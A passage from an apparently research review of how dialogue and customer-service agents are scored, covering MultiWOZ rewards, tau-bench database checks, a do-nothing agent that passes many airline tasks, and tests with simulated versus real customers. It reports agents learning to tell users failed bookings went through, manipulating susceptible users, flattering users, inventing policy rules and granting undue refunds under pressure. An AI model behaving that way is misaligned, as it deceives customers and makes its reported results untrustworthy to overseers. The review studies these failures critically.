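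Cheng and colleagues added two automatic scores to measure such changes. The sentence score measures how improbable the wording is under a language model tuned on MultiWOZ (lower is better). The session score comes from the coherence classifier described in the section on MultiWOZ (higher is better). After reinforcement learning, the average sentence score worsened from 0.79 to 0.87 and the session score from 97.1 to 93.8. They conclude that using success as the reward may damage the quality of the text.

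That conclusion is plausible, but these scores are weak evidence for it. The human conversations in the test set have a sentence score of 1.44 and a session score of 93.1, both worse than the retrained system's. Predictable wording improves the sentence score, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge, so a worse score can reflect either garbled text such as "Cote is cb21uf" or the ordinary variety of human speech. The results also vary between runs. The run with the highest Success rate, 98.5%, has the same sentence score as the system before reinforcement learning. The fall in the session score is the firmer finding because it occurred in all five runs.

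Cheng and colleagues then tried adding the quality scores to the reward:

R = Success + α × (1 / sentence score) + β × session score

The paper sets either α or β to 0.1 and the other to 0, and reports five runs of each version. The averages below come from the individual runs in its appendix.

| Reward | Average Success | Lowest and highest Success | Average sentence score | Average session score |
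|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (imitation only) | 91.0 | – | 0.79 | 97.1 |
| Success | 97.1 | 95.7, 98.5 | 0.87 | 93.8 |
| Success and sentence score | 90.8 | 79.6, 96.9 | 0.83 | 93.9 |
| Success and session score | 88.8 | 84.0, 92.4 | 0.85 | 93.5 |

Over all five runs, both versions lost the whole average gain in Success, and rewarding the session score did not raise that score. The main text of the paper gives two runs of each version, including one that looks like a solution, in which the reward with the sentence score produced 96.4% Success and a session score of 97.3. The reward formula may contribute to the average loss. With a sentence score of 0.8, a failed conversation receives a reward of 0.125 instead of 0, so training makes the replies in failed conversations more likely as well. Adding the bonus only when the conversation succeeds would remove that effect.

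### Showing the user everything

Success can also become meaningless without any reward or training. The system in *Collaborative and Proactive Management of Task-Oriented Conversations* uses GPT-4o with written instructions. It uses a table of all matching entities, ranked by any user preferences that do not fit a slot. The paper acknowledges that Inform and Success coincide with this table.

The table is a design choice, and a good one for many users. When nothing matches, the system also proposes small changes. If there is no moderately priced Italian restaurant, for example, it might suggest a cheap Italian one or a moderately priced European one. The system gets little credit for this when it is tested on recorded user messages, because those messages can't change in response to the suggestion.

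The design exposes a weakness in the rule, since a system that ignores every question can pass. The paper's evaluation does not check actions either. In one conversation printed in the paper, the user asks for train tickets for seven people. The system records the number, shows a table of trains and ends the conversation without confirming a booking or giving a reference number. The researchers find no fault with the system and discuss only an error in the dataset's label for the direction of travel. Their stated aim is to find the right entities, and by that standard the conversation succeeds, even though the user has no tickets.

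Displaying complete descriptions does not raise every kind of success score. FnCTOD, which *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* compares with LUSTER, also tends to return complete descriptions after only a loose search. In live conversations with a simulated user, where success required a booking if the goal included one, FnCTOD succeeded in 32.3% of cases and LUSTER without its emotional components in 54.4%. The two systems differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to the long descriptions, but the descriptions did not guarantee success.

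### Penalties and learned rewards

The most direct way to discourage unrequested details is to add precision to the reward. In the hotel example from the section on ConvLab, four extra details cut F1 from 1 to 0.33, so a reward based on F1 would strongly discourage listing every detail.

A precision penalty would discourage systems from giving unrequested information, even to a traveller who likes to see it all in a table. A system trained for high precision might also withhold useful information, such as the closing time of the hotel's reception, because nobody asked for it. Developers therefore need to find out what their service's users want before choosing the weight of the penalty.

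Another approach is to learn the reward from data. In *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*, Takanobu and colleagues used human conversations to train a reward model alongside the dialogue system, so that actions resembling those of human clerks received higher rewards. Designers then don't have to list every unwanted behaviour. For example, the reward should discourage reciting a phone number on every turn, because clerks would rarely do that. But resemblance to clerks is also a proxy, so a learned reward can reproduce their mistakes and may penalise a good action that they never took. The sentence and session scores that Cheng and colleagues tried as rewards were also learned from MultiWOZ, and they made the results less stable.

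### Adding users' reactions to the reward

LUSTER's reward combines success with the user's apparent feelings. At each turn the system generates six replies, and a simulated user reacts to each with one of seven emotions, such as satisfied, neutral or dissatisfied. A positive emotion counts as 1, a neutral one as 0 and a negative one as −1. The sentiment reward for a reply is its score minus the average of the six, divided by their standard deviation. If three replies please the simulated user and three leave it neutral, the first three receive a reward of 1 and the others −1. If all six produce the same reaction, the training procedure discards them.

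The full reward is

R = 0.1 × A + r

where r is the sentiment reward and A is an estimate of how much the reply improves the conversation's expected total of success points. Success and failure differ by 120 points, so A can be large in a turn that decides the outcome, and even a tenth of it can outweigh r, which cannot exceed about 2.2 with six replies. In a routine turn, A is probably close to zero and sentiment matters more.

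*All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue* reports the effect of each reward on two versions of LUSTER, one based on the language model Llama-3.2-3B and the other on Phi-3.5-mini, in 3,000 simulated conversations per system. Sentiment is the average emotion score per user turn. A concept error occurs when a reply omits a value the system had chosen to give or adds one it had not.

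| Language model | Training | Success | Sentiment | Concept errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Imitation with emotion labels | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
| Llama | Then sentiment reward | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| Llama | Then success reward | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| Llama | Then both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |
| Phi | Imitation with emotion labels | 47.5% | 0.310 | 1.38% |
| Phi | Then sentiment reward | 49.8% | 0.345 | 1.79% |
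| Phi | Then success reward | 50.8% | 0.324 | 1.51% |
| Phi | Then both rewards | 51.2% | 0.316 | 1.77% |

The combined reward gives the highest success rate with both models, but it beats the success reward alone by only 1.1 points with Llama and 0.4 with Phi. Differences that small could easily arise by chance in 3,000 conversations. With Phi, adding the sentiment reward to the success reward slightly lowered sentiment. The table supports the more modest claim that developers can add a sentiment reward without an apparent loss of success.

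Training for success also increased concept errors with both models. One possible reason is that the program that estimates A receives a simplified description of each action, with the values removed. The description shows that the system gave a phone number or a departure day, but not which one. Placeholders cause the same problem in the MultiWOZ script.

### The trial with real users

The EmoLoop trial mentioned in the first section also included two versions of LUSTER. After discarding low-quality conversations, the researchers had 86 ratings for EmoLoop (an earlier modular system that also uses sentiment rewards), 98 for LUSTER without emotion modelling or reinforcement learning, and 99 for full LUSTER.

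| System | Valid ratings | Said the task succeeded | Average sentiment (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmoLoop | 86 | 82.6% | 3.86 |
| LUSTER without emotion or reinforcement learning | 98 | 87.8% | 4.05 |
| LUSTER | 99 | 90.9% | 4.22 |

The ranking of the systems is encouraging, but the trial cannot show that the combined reward caused it. The paper marks statistical significance only against EmoLoop, which has a different architecture. The two LUSTER systems differ by about three points on success, which could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. Even a larger gap would not identify the cause, because the full system adds emotion labels, a sentiment reward and a success reward all at once.

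The significance marks for task success may also overstate the evidence. The percentages correspond to 71 of 86 users for EmoLoop and 90 of 99 for LUSTER. In a standard two-sided test that treats the ratings as independent, a difference at least this large has a probability of about 0.09 if the systems are equally good, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers may have used a different test.

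The question about success covered three things: whether the system found what the user was looking for, gave all the information needed and, if the user had asked for a booking, supplied a reference number. A person could truthfully answer yes to all three even if the system had booked the wrong nights, so the human judgment, like the script, can miss this error.

In the trial's logs, LUSTER asked for clarification in 72.7% of conversations, compared with 53.1% for the version without emotion or reinforcement learning, and ended warmly in 22.2%, compared with 10.2%. More clarification should help when a request is vague, and many participants wrote very short requests. It can also be unnecessary. For example, after one user had received everything and written "ok cool thanks!", the system asked what day they wanted to travel. The warm endings are as ambiguous as LAVA's stock phrases, because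 a friendly goodbye is polite but may also be an easy way to get a positive reaction from a simulated user.

### Training on approval alone

Success rules miss much of what users need, but training on users' reactions instead can lower task success. When the Llama version of LUSTER was trained with only the sentiment reward, sentiment rose from 0.342 to 0.404 while success fell from 54.7% to 49.0%. This matches the pattern in Skalse and colleagues' definition, with sentiment as the proxy and success as the true reward. The LUSTER researchers suggest that the system could please the simulated user even when its reply contained invented or incomplete information. With Phi, both measures rose under the same reward. A reward that works with one model may therefore fail with another, so developers have to check task success separately each time.

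The reactions came from a simulator that predicts emotions poorly, with an F1 of 52.1% averaged over emotion categories. Better ratings would not remove the underlying problem, because users can only react to what they know when they rate.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained language models on ratings from simulated users in several settings, including a booking assistant. The trained model learned to tell users that failed bookings had gone through. This is the silent booking failure from the first section, except that here training produced the false announcement.

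In the same study, models learned to single out susceptible users, even when they were only 2% of all users, and behaved normally with everyone else. This would barely affect an average over all conversations. Further safety training and filtering out bad replies with other language models helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because the study used 2024 models and simulated users, it shows what behavior user approval can reward but doesn't measure how often booking services deceive their customers.

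In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the changes had probably weakened the main reward that had kept such behaviour in check. Although this case did not involve bookings, real users' ratings had the kind of effect that the simulated ratings had suggested.

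A booking service has an advantage over a general chatbot because its database records whether a reservation exists and for which nights. Developers can give credit for a good rating only if the reservation matches the user's request, and they can ask for the rating after the stay. The database check also needs careful design because an agent can pass some such checks by doing nothing, as the section on τ-bench explains.

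## τ-bench: success judged by the final state of a database

MultiWOZ and ConvLab judge success mostly by what the system and the user said to each other. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built at the customer-service company Sierra, checks the service's records. The system under test is an agent, a language model that can call tools as well as write messages. The tools are functions that read or change a database of orders or flights. A second language model plays the customer, and when the conversation ends, a script compares the database with the state it should be in.

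### The customer, the policy and the reward

The benchmark covers an online shop and an airline:

| | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 115 | 50 |
| Database | 500 users, 50 products, 1,000 orders | 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations |
| Tools that change the database | 7 | 6 |
| Other tools | 8 | 7 |

The agent also receives a written policy. For example, the shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, and the airline's baggage allowance depends on membership tier and cabin. The tools enforce some rules by returning an error, such as when the agent tries to use a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. The agent must apply other rules itself, such as working out how many bags a passenger must pay for, and the booking tool accepts whatever number the agent enters.

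Each task has an instruction for the simulated customer and an annotation for the scoring script, and the agent sees neither. In one retail task, the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. If she can make only the return or the exchange, she wants whichever saves more money, and she wants to know both amounts. The return is worth $54.04 and the exchange $41.64. The annotation therefore lists one database change (the return of the bottle, with a refund to her credit card) and two pieces of text, "54.04" and "41.64".

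The reward for a conversation is

r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database is identical to the annotated one, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required text. Both are otherwise 0, so a conversation has to pass both tests. Mei Davis's conversation could go as follows:

| What the agent does | r_action | r_output | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the bottle and states both amounts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
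| Returns the bottle and states only $54.04 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes the exchange instead and states both amounts | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Returns the bottle to a different payment method and states both amounts | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Returns the bottle without asking her to confirm, and states both amounts | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The last conversation breaks the shop's policy, which requires the customer's confirmation. Yao and colleagues give this example and acknowledge that a reward of 1 might be necessary but not sufficient for success.

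### What a database check adds

A database check would fail the traveller's hotel booking for the wrong nights, which passed the MultiWOZ script and one of ConvLab's success rules. It would also fail the booking that the system announced but never made. If the required text included the hotel's phone number, an invented number would fail too.

The comparison covers the whole database, so it also detects changes that nobody asked for. An agent that books the right hotel but also cancels the traveller's train would fail, even if the transcript never mentioned the train.

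Because the check is this strict, each task must have exactly one correct final state. If three cheap central hotels have rooms, three different reservations would satisfy the traveller, but the script would accept only one. The instruction has to rule out the other two, perhaps by adding that she wants the cheapest. Real customers often don't mind which of several options they get, but this kind of test has to omit such requests or make them more specific.

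To make each task's outcome unique, Yao and colleagues wrote a first version of the instruction, ran an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo, read the transcript, removed any ambiguity and tried again. They ran every retail task more than 40 times and checked those with little or no success. Even so, when they examined 40 failed conversations from a later run with GPT-4o, they found that typos or ambiguities in the instructions had caused four of the failures, and fixed them. Looking for tasks that agents nearly always fail is a good way to find unfair failures, but it can't find tasks that agents pass too easily.

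The check on the agent's messages is much looser. The script only searches for the required text, so an agent that told Mei Davis "You would save either $54.04 or $41.64, I can't tell which is which" would pass that part of the test.

### Success in every trial

The simulated customer words its messages differently each time, so an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") to measure this. It is the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent trials of the same task, averaged over tasks. If the testers run a task n times and the agent succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

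pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n, so the formula gives the share of those choices that contain only successes. A similar measure, pass@k, is the chance of at least one success in k trials. Programmers use it for generated code because they can test several attempts and keep one that works, which a customer changing a flight cannot do.

Suppose the testers run four tasks four times each:

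| Task | Successes | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 | pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 of 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 2 of 4 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Task B's four trials form six possible pairs, three of which contain only successes, so its pass^2 is 3/6. The same 16 conversations give a score of 25% if the agent must succeed in every trial of a task, or 75% if one success is enough.

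GPT-4o, the best agent in the original study, had a pass^1 of 61.2% on retail tasks, but its pass^8 was below 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have fallen even further, to about 2%. The agent must therefore have almost always completed some tasks and usually failed others.

Pass^1 is closer than pass^8 to the share of customers who get what they want, so a pass^8 of 25% should not be read as that share. A high pass^8 helps a company decide which kinds of request it can safely hand over. Pass^8 measures reliability in the sense of the first section, so it can't correct a flaw in the scoring rule that affects every trial in the same way.

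### An agent that does nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found such a flaw. It scored a trivial agent that returns empty responses. The agent passed 6% of the retail tasks and 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% that Yao and colleagues had reported for GPT-4o on the airline tasks.

The trivial agent passes because some customers ask for things that the policy forbids, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the reservation, explains the rule and leaves the ticket unchanged, so the correct final database is the same as the initial one. An agent that never replies also leaves the database unchanged, so r_action is 1. If the task has no required text, r_output is also 1.

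An agent that does nothing passes 19 of the 50 airline tasks, or 38%. pass^k does not reveal the problem, because such an agent behaves identically in every trial and therefore scores 38% for any k. If a software fault cut an agent off from its tools before it had changed anything, the testers could see a respectable airline score and not realise that the agent had done no work.

The 19 refusal tasks do penalise an agent for granting requests it should refuse, which is a serious fault in customer service. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from GPT-4o's instructions, its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%, far below the score for doing nothing, probably because it granted many such requests. But the script can't distinguish an agent that refused from one that did nothing.

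An agent that read the reservation and correctly refused deserves its reward, so the flaw does not inflate every agent's score by 38 points, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as overestimating performance by 38%. It does make scores uncertain. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports 54.0% on the airline tasks, or 27 of 50, for an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1. At least eight of those 27 tasks required the agent to do something, and up to 19 could have been passes by default. Finding out how many it earned would require reading the transcripts.

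Zhu and colleagues found a second shortcut. In 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks, the required text appears word for word in the database, so an agent can pass by sending the user the whole database. Together with the tasks that need no action, this would give a useless agent a score of 40% on airline and 9.6% on retail.

### Task validity and outcome validity

Zhu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of validity that such benchmarks can lack. A benchmark has task validity if the agents that can solve a task are exactly those with the ability it is meant to test. It has outcome validity if a positive result indicates that the agent solved the task. Benchmarks that score repairs to computer programs can lack outcome validity, because a faulty repair can pass all the developers' tests if none of them covers the case in which it fails.

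A benchmark needs both task validity, which links ability to task success, and outcome validity, which links task success to the score. Seven of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

The do-nothing agent shows how hard it can be to tell task validity from outcome validity. Zhu and colleagues first present it as a failure of task validity, because the agent passes without any knowledge of ticketing rules. In their detailed findings, they list it under the checks for outcome validity, because the correct final state is trivial to reach. The right classification depends on what counts as solving the task. If the task is to leave the database as the policy requires, the agent should pass and the task is badly designed. But the agent should fail if the task is to deal properly with a customer who wants something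 impossible, and then the script is wrong to pass it. The second reading is closer to what a company would want to know.

On that reading, the remedy is to check for evidence of a proper refusal. The script could require the agent to have opened the relevant reservation, and a person or a language model could check that it explained the correct rule. An easier precaution is to print the do-nothing agent's score next to every other score, which fits the checklist's advice to report baselines.

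### Correct work marked wrong

The database check can also fail agents that did nothing wrong. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in the logs of 13 agents on the airline tasks. The agents used models such as GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. A log records everything an agent received, did and wrote during a task, including tool calls that the customer never saw.

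Kirgis and colleagues started with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time, and tasks that the more capable agents failed more often than the weaker ones. Two language models then read failed conversations along with the policy and the answer key, and judged whether the agent should have passed. Finally, the researchers checked each task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks:

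- In nine, the answer key contradicted the policy. For example, the key cancelled a reservation that the policy did not allow anyone to cancel, so an agent that obeyed the policy failed.
- In eight, the customer's instruction was ambiguous. One simulated customer confused the direction of a flight.
- In eight, the database, a tool or the scoring program was at fault. One tool charged for a cabin upgrade without changing the cabin, and a programming error caused the script to reject correct cancellations.

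Yao and colleagues allowed that an agent might receive a reward of 1 without succeeding. In these tasks, an agent can also serve the customer correctly and score 0.

Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the 13 agents' average pass^5 from 20.8% to 40.0%. Kirgis and colleagues say the original score underestimated the agents' ability by nearly 50%. The score nearly doubled mainly because the number of tasks halved while the average number passed barely changed, from 10.4 of 50 to 10 of 25. The agents therefore almost never passed a faulty task five times out of five (about 1.6% of the time). Removing tasks that every agent fails will always raise the average, and the researchers began their search with such tasks. The validity of the new score therefore depends on how sound their reasons were for removing each task.

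Those reasons are mostly convincing, but other auditors flagged a different set of tasks. A team at Amazon AGI had independently flagged 24, including 20 of the same 25. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks. The language models flagged many more tasks than either team, 35 for GPT-5 and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Relying on GPT-5 alone would have meant discarding 12 tasks that the human auditors considered sound.

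The procedure also cannot find passes that an agent did not earn, because its instructions tell the language models to stop if the benchmark marked the conversation as a success. The original average of 20.8% is well below the 38% that an agent gets for doing nothing. Removing the faulty tasks raised the real agents' scores, but it could also have raised the do-nothing score, and anyone who uses the remaining 25 tasks should measure that score first.

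*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) calls the database check "a rigorous, deterministic evaluation criterion". The check is deterministic because the same final database always gets the same result, but if the answer key contains an error, such as cancelling the wrong reservation, the script will grade incorrectly in the same way every time.

Kirgis and colleagues also used the logs to study how agents respond to pressure. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer was told to push for something the policy forbids. Agents based on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had about the same pass^5, but the GPT-4 Turbo agent was roughly four times as likely to give in and grant an undue refund, credit or upgrade. The database check marks each of these as a failure, but a success rate gives them the same weight as conversations the agent failed to finish. The difference would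 matter to an airline, particularly once passengers learned that they could get undue refunds by persisting.

### The right result by the wrong procedure

An agent can also earn the reward and still mistreat the customer. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call this a corrupt success. For example, an agent might change a reservation correctly, leaving the database in the right state, but tell the customer a cancellation rule it invented or claim to have checked something it never looked up.

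Cao and colleagues tested three models as agents, with GPT-4.1 as the customer and four trials per task:

| Model | Retail success | Retail pass^4 | Airline success | Airline pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 31% | 48% | 28% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 46% | 40% | 18% |

GPT-5 then judged each conversation with access to the policy, the correct answer and the full record. Two checks covered customer service: whether the agent respected the customer's stated preferences and whether it answered every direct question. Four covered the agent's honesty and obedience: whether it followed the policy, described the policy accurately, did what it claimed to have done, and reported data correctly. A conversation previously counted as a success lost that status if it failed any check.

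Between 27% and 78% of the successes failed at least one check, depending on the model and the domain. Removing these successes lowered pass^4 to between 2% and 24% and changed the ranking of the models.

These figures need careful reading because one failed check on one turn disqualifies a conversation. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of flawless conversations on each of six checks, and its errors are independent, it will disqualify about 26% of flawless conversations (1 − 0.95⁶), close to the lower end of the reported range. If a task requires four clean conversations in a row, a perfect agent would pass only about 29% of tasks. The judge was also one of the three models under test. The upper end of the range is much harder to attribute to the judge's mistakes.

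"Corrupt" also covers both serious and minor faults. If an agent cancels a ticket against the rules, the airline may have to reverse the cancellation, while an agent that overlooks a minor question has given slightly poor service. The breakdown by type is therefore more informative than the total. Cao and colleagues analysed 131 cases by hand and found that the models failed in different ways. Breaking or misstating the policy accounted for 78% of Kimi-K2-Thinking's violations, while Mistral-Large-3 mostly misreported data or policy, and GPT-5's errors were spread across several types.

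The same reading revealed faults in the benchmark, some of which Kirgis and colleagues also found. Some task definitions left out legitimate ways to help the customer, so an agent that found one would leave the database in a different final state and score 0. In other cases, the simulated customer behaved oddly, which led the agent to succeed by accident.

### Replacing the simulated customer with people

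Every score so far comes from a test in which a language model simulates the customer. Two studies in 2026 replaced the simulated customer with people and kept the rest of the test, including the scoring script.

In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested an agent based on GPT-4o on 18 retail tasks. To select them, they ran each candidate task five times with GPT-4o as the customer and chose three tasks at each level of success, from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5. They recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 in most groups, and gave each person four tasks.

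The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with American participants. Its average with the simulated customer was fixed at 50% by how the researchers chose the tasks. The overall difference is small because larger differences at individual difficulty levels partly cancel out. The agent succeeded with only 39.0% of people on tasks it had passed in three of five simulated runs, and with 30.8% on tasks it had failed in all five. The mean absolute gap across difficulty levels was 15.1 percentage points.

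The result for the hardest tasks is partly due to how they were selected. A task with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "0%" tasks would probably have done better in a sixth simulated run too. Selection is less likely to explain the drop from 60% to 39.0% in the middle of the range, though that drop is based on three tasks.

The success rate also depends on which model simulates the customer. With the agent unchanged, the success rate on all 115 retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 simulated the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A difference of that size could easily determine which of two agents ranks higher on a leaderboard if their developers used different simulators.

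The agent's success rate also differed between groups of people. It was 50.6% in conversations with white American speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among participants aged 55 and over, the difference was 19 percentage points, although one of those groups had only 22 members. Differences between countries were small and not significant. Testing with a single simulated customer produces only one success rate, so it cannot show whether an agent serves some customers worse than others.

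To find out who caused the failures, the researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind:

| Cause of the failure | Simulated customers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 48.9% | 24.5% |
| Customer | 40.0% | 62.2% |
| Both | 2.2% | 11.1% |
| Other | 8.9% | 2.2% |

The researchers attribute the customers' errors to the ambiguity, misunderstanding and partial compliance that people bring to a conversation. A good agent should handle many of these. But the participants were acting out someone else's request, which people in such tests sometimes forget or misread. A real customer who wants to return a water bottle won't forget which item she meant. Some of the failures with people may therefore be caused by the experiment rather than the agent.

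In a larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 people in the United States to cover all 165 tasks, with three conversations per task, and compared the results with those from 31 simulators. The agent, based on GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most general-purpose models, in up to 77.8% of conversations. It succeeded less often with four models that developers had specially trained to imitate users or behave like people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' difficulty in following complex instructions, so a lower success rate does not by itself show that a simulator is more realistic.

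The simulators were wordier and more polite than the people. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of the participants' messages. Polite expressions appeared in 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages and 15.3% of the participants'. In one retail task, a participant who wanted to return an air purifier gave a name and postcode, but not in a full sentence, got an error, and took eight turns to finish. GPT-4o wrote full sentences that anticipated the agent's next question and finished in three turns.

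Changing the simulator's instructions has had mixed results. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. Its messages became less polite, as intended, but it expressed too much doubt and showed less emotion than before. Its similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on the researchers' 100-point index. Seshadri and colleagues had more success with a narrower instruction to limit politeness. It reduced the gap for some of the groups that the simulator represented worst.

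Participants also reported whether the agent had completed their task. They reported success about as often when the database was wrong as when it was right. They judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful.

In Zhou and colleagues' data, the reward is weakly associated with the participants' answers (0.168 on a scale from 0 to 1), so they slightly overstate their result when they call the reward "orthogonal" to the quality that people perceive. The association comes at least partly from correct refusals. When participants said that the agent had clearly explained why the policy prevented it from helping, the reward was 1 in 81% of cases. A yes-or-no success question would have mixed these conversations with ordinary failures.

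When participants and the script disagree, either could be wrong. Participants could not inspect the database, so some may have believed a return had gone through when it hadn't. But if half of the airline tasks are faulty, some of the zeros must be the script's mistakes. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) counts a scoring program as correct when its result matches the judgment of an expert who has read the full record of the conversation and the tool calls. A similar expert review of the conversations that customers liked and the script failed would show which customers were misled and which answer keys were faulty.

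### Successors and recent scores

τ²-bench, a 2025 successor, lets the customer act as well as talk. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes the benchmark's 114 new telecom tasks, which imitate technical support. The agent and the customer each have their own tools and have to solve the problem together. This is closer to many real service calls, but a simulated customer that changes the wrong setting, or reports a change it never made, can now affect the outcome directly. The GAUGE study in the next section collected satisfaction ratings for conversations from τ²-bench. Sierra has also released τ³-bench, which extends the series to "knowledge and voice" (*Prefix Executability*, 2026).

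Because more now depends on the simulator, *UserProxyBench* (2026) scores it separately from the agent. A simulated customer loses marks if it reveals information too early, invents facts or ends the conversation too soon. This scoring could detect some accidental successes and unfair failures. But it measures whether the simulator follows its instructions, and a simulator could follow them perfectly and still be far more patient than any real customer.

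Developers also train agents on conversations with these simulated customers, as in *MUA-RL*. An agent trained with customers who answer every question fully and never get annoyed gets little practice in handling three-word replies.

Published scores on the airline tasks have risen since 2024, though not steadily:

| Agent | Reported by | Airline success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yao and colleagues | 35.2% |
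| Does nothing | Zhu and colleagues | 38% |
| GPT-5 | *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* | 30.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* | 54.0% |
| GPT-5 | Cao and colleagues | 60% |

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table shows how the benchmark has behaved, not which agents are best in late 2026. The two GPT-5 results are 30 points apart. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* ran its models inside a general-purpose agent program and used GPT-5 at a medium reasoning setting, and the simulated customers and task versions may also have differed. Because the set-up can change scores this much, a comparison between two agents means little unless the same team ran both with the same software, simulator and tasks.

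## GAUGE: satisfied customers whose task had failed

Companies often have to choose between several versions of a customer-service agent, and testing each one on people is slow, so many teams use a cheap release test instead. A simulated customer talks to each version, a language model judge scores the transcripts, and the team releases the version with the highest average score. Teams usually check the judge by comparing its scores with people's satisfaction ratings. In *GAUGE*, a study from Amazon, Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) asked whether that is the right comparison. They used τ²-bench, which checks the outcome of each conversation with a script, to measure how often approved conversations had succeeded.

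### The conversations and the panel

The study has two main sets of conversations. For the 25-agent set, the researchers ran 14 language models from six providers (Anthropic, DeepSeek, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI and Qwen) at two temperatures each. Temperature controls how much a model's wording varies from run to run. They dropped three of the 28 combinations for technical reasons. The remaining 25 agents produced 3,691 scored conversations (2,487 with the online shop and 1,204 with the airline), of which 40.2% failed.

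GAUGE's 12-setting set contains 720 conversations, all with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent. The instructions and tools stayed the same, but four of the settings crippled the agent, for example by stopping every conversation after six steps or cutting off every reply at 96 tokens. The crippled agents succeeded about 5% of the time and the others about 65%. The simulated customer had one of six temperaments, from cooperative to impatient and rude.

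Three people then read 150 transcripts and rated each from 1 to 7 on satisfaction, respect, clarity, helpfulness and whether they would come back. They read only the messages a customer would have seen, and didn't know the outcome or which agent had produced the transcript. Their satisfaction ratings agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

The main text describes the 150 transcripts as a stratified sample of 85 retail and 65 airline conversations. They appear to come from the 12-setting set, since an appendix table gives the panel's average rating for each setting. Those 12 ratings average 3.90, close to the panel's overall average of 3.88, so each setting probably contributed about a dozen transcripts. The panel therefore rated a single model, which was impaired in a third of the conversations, and none of the 14 models in the 25-agent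 set.

### Forty satisfactory conversations

Bodhwani and colleagues counted a conversation as satisfactory if the panel rated it 5 or higher. Forty of the 150 qualified:

| Panel's rating | Failed | Succeeded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or higher | 23 | 17 | 57.5% |
| Below 5 | 63 | 47 | 57.3% |
| All transcripts | 86 | 64 | 57.3% |

The failure rate among the satisfactory conversations, 57.5%, is nearly identical to the rate among all conversations, shown in the last row. Picking the conversations that the panel liked was therefore no better for finding successful ones than picking 40 transcripts at random. The 57.5% can only be interpreted against the overall rate: it would make a high rating a good sign if 90% of all the conversations had failed, and a warning if only 10% had.

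The paper also tests the 57.5% against a ceiling of 20%, the largest share of failures that the researchers think a sound release test should let through. The difference is highly significant (p = 2 × 10⁻⁷), but 40 transcripts drawn at random from this pool would almost certainly have exceeded 20% too. The researchers acknowledge that the base rate is the primary comparison for satisfaction ratings.

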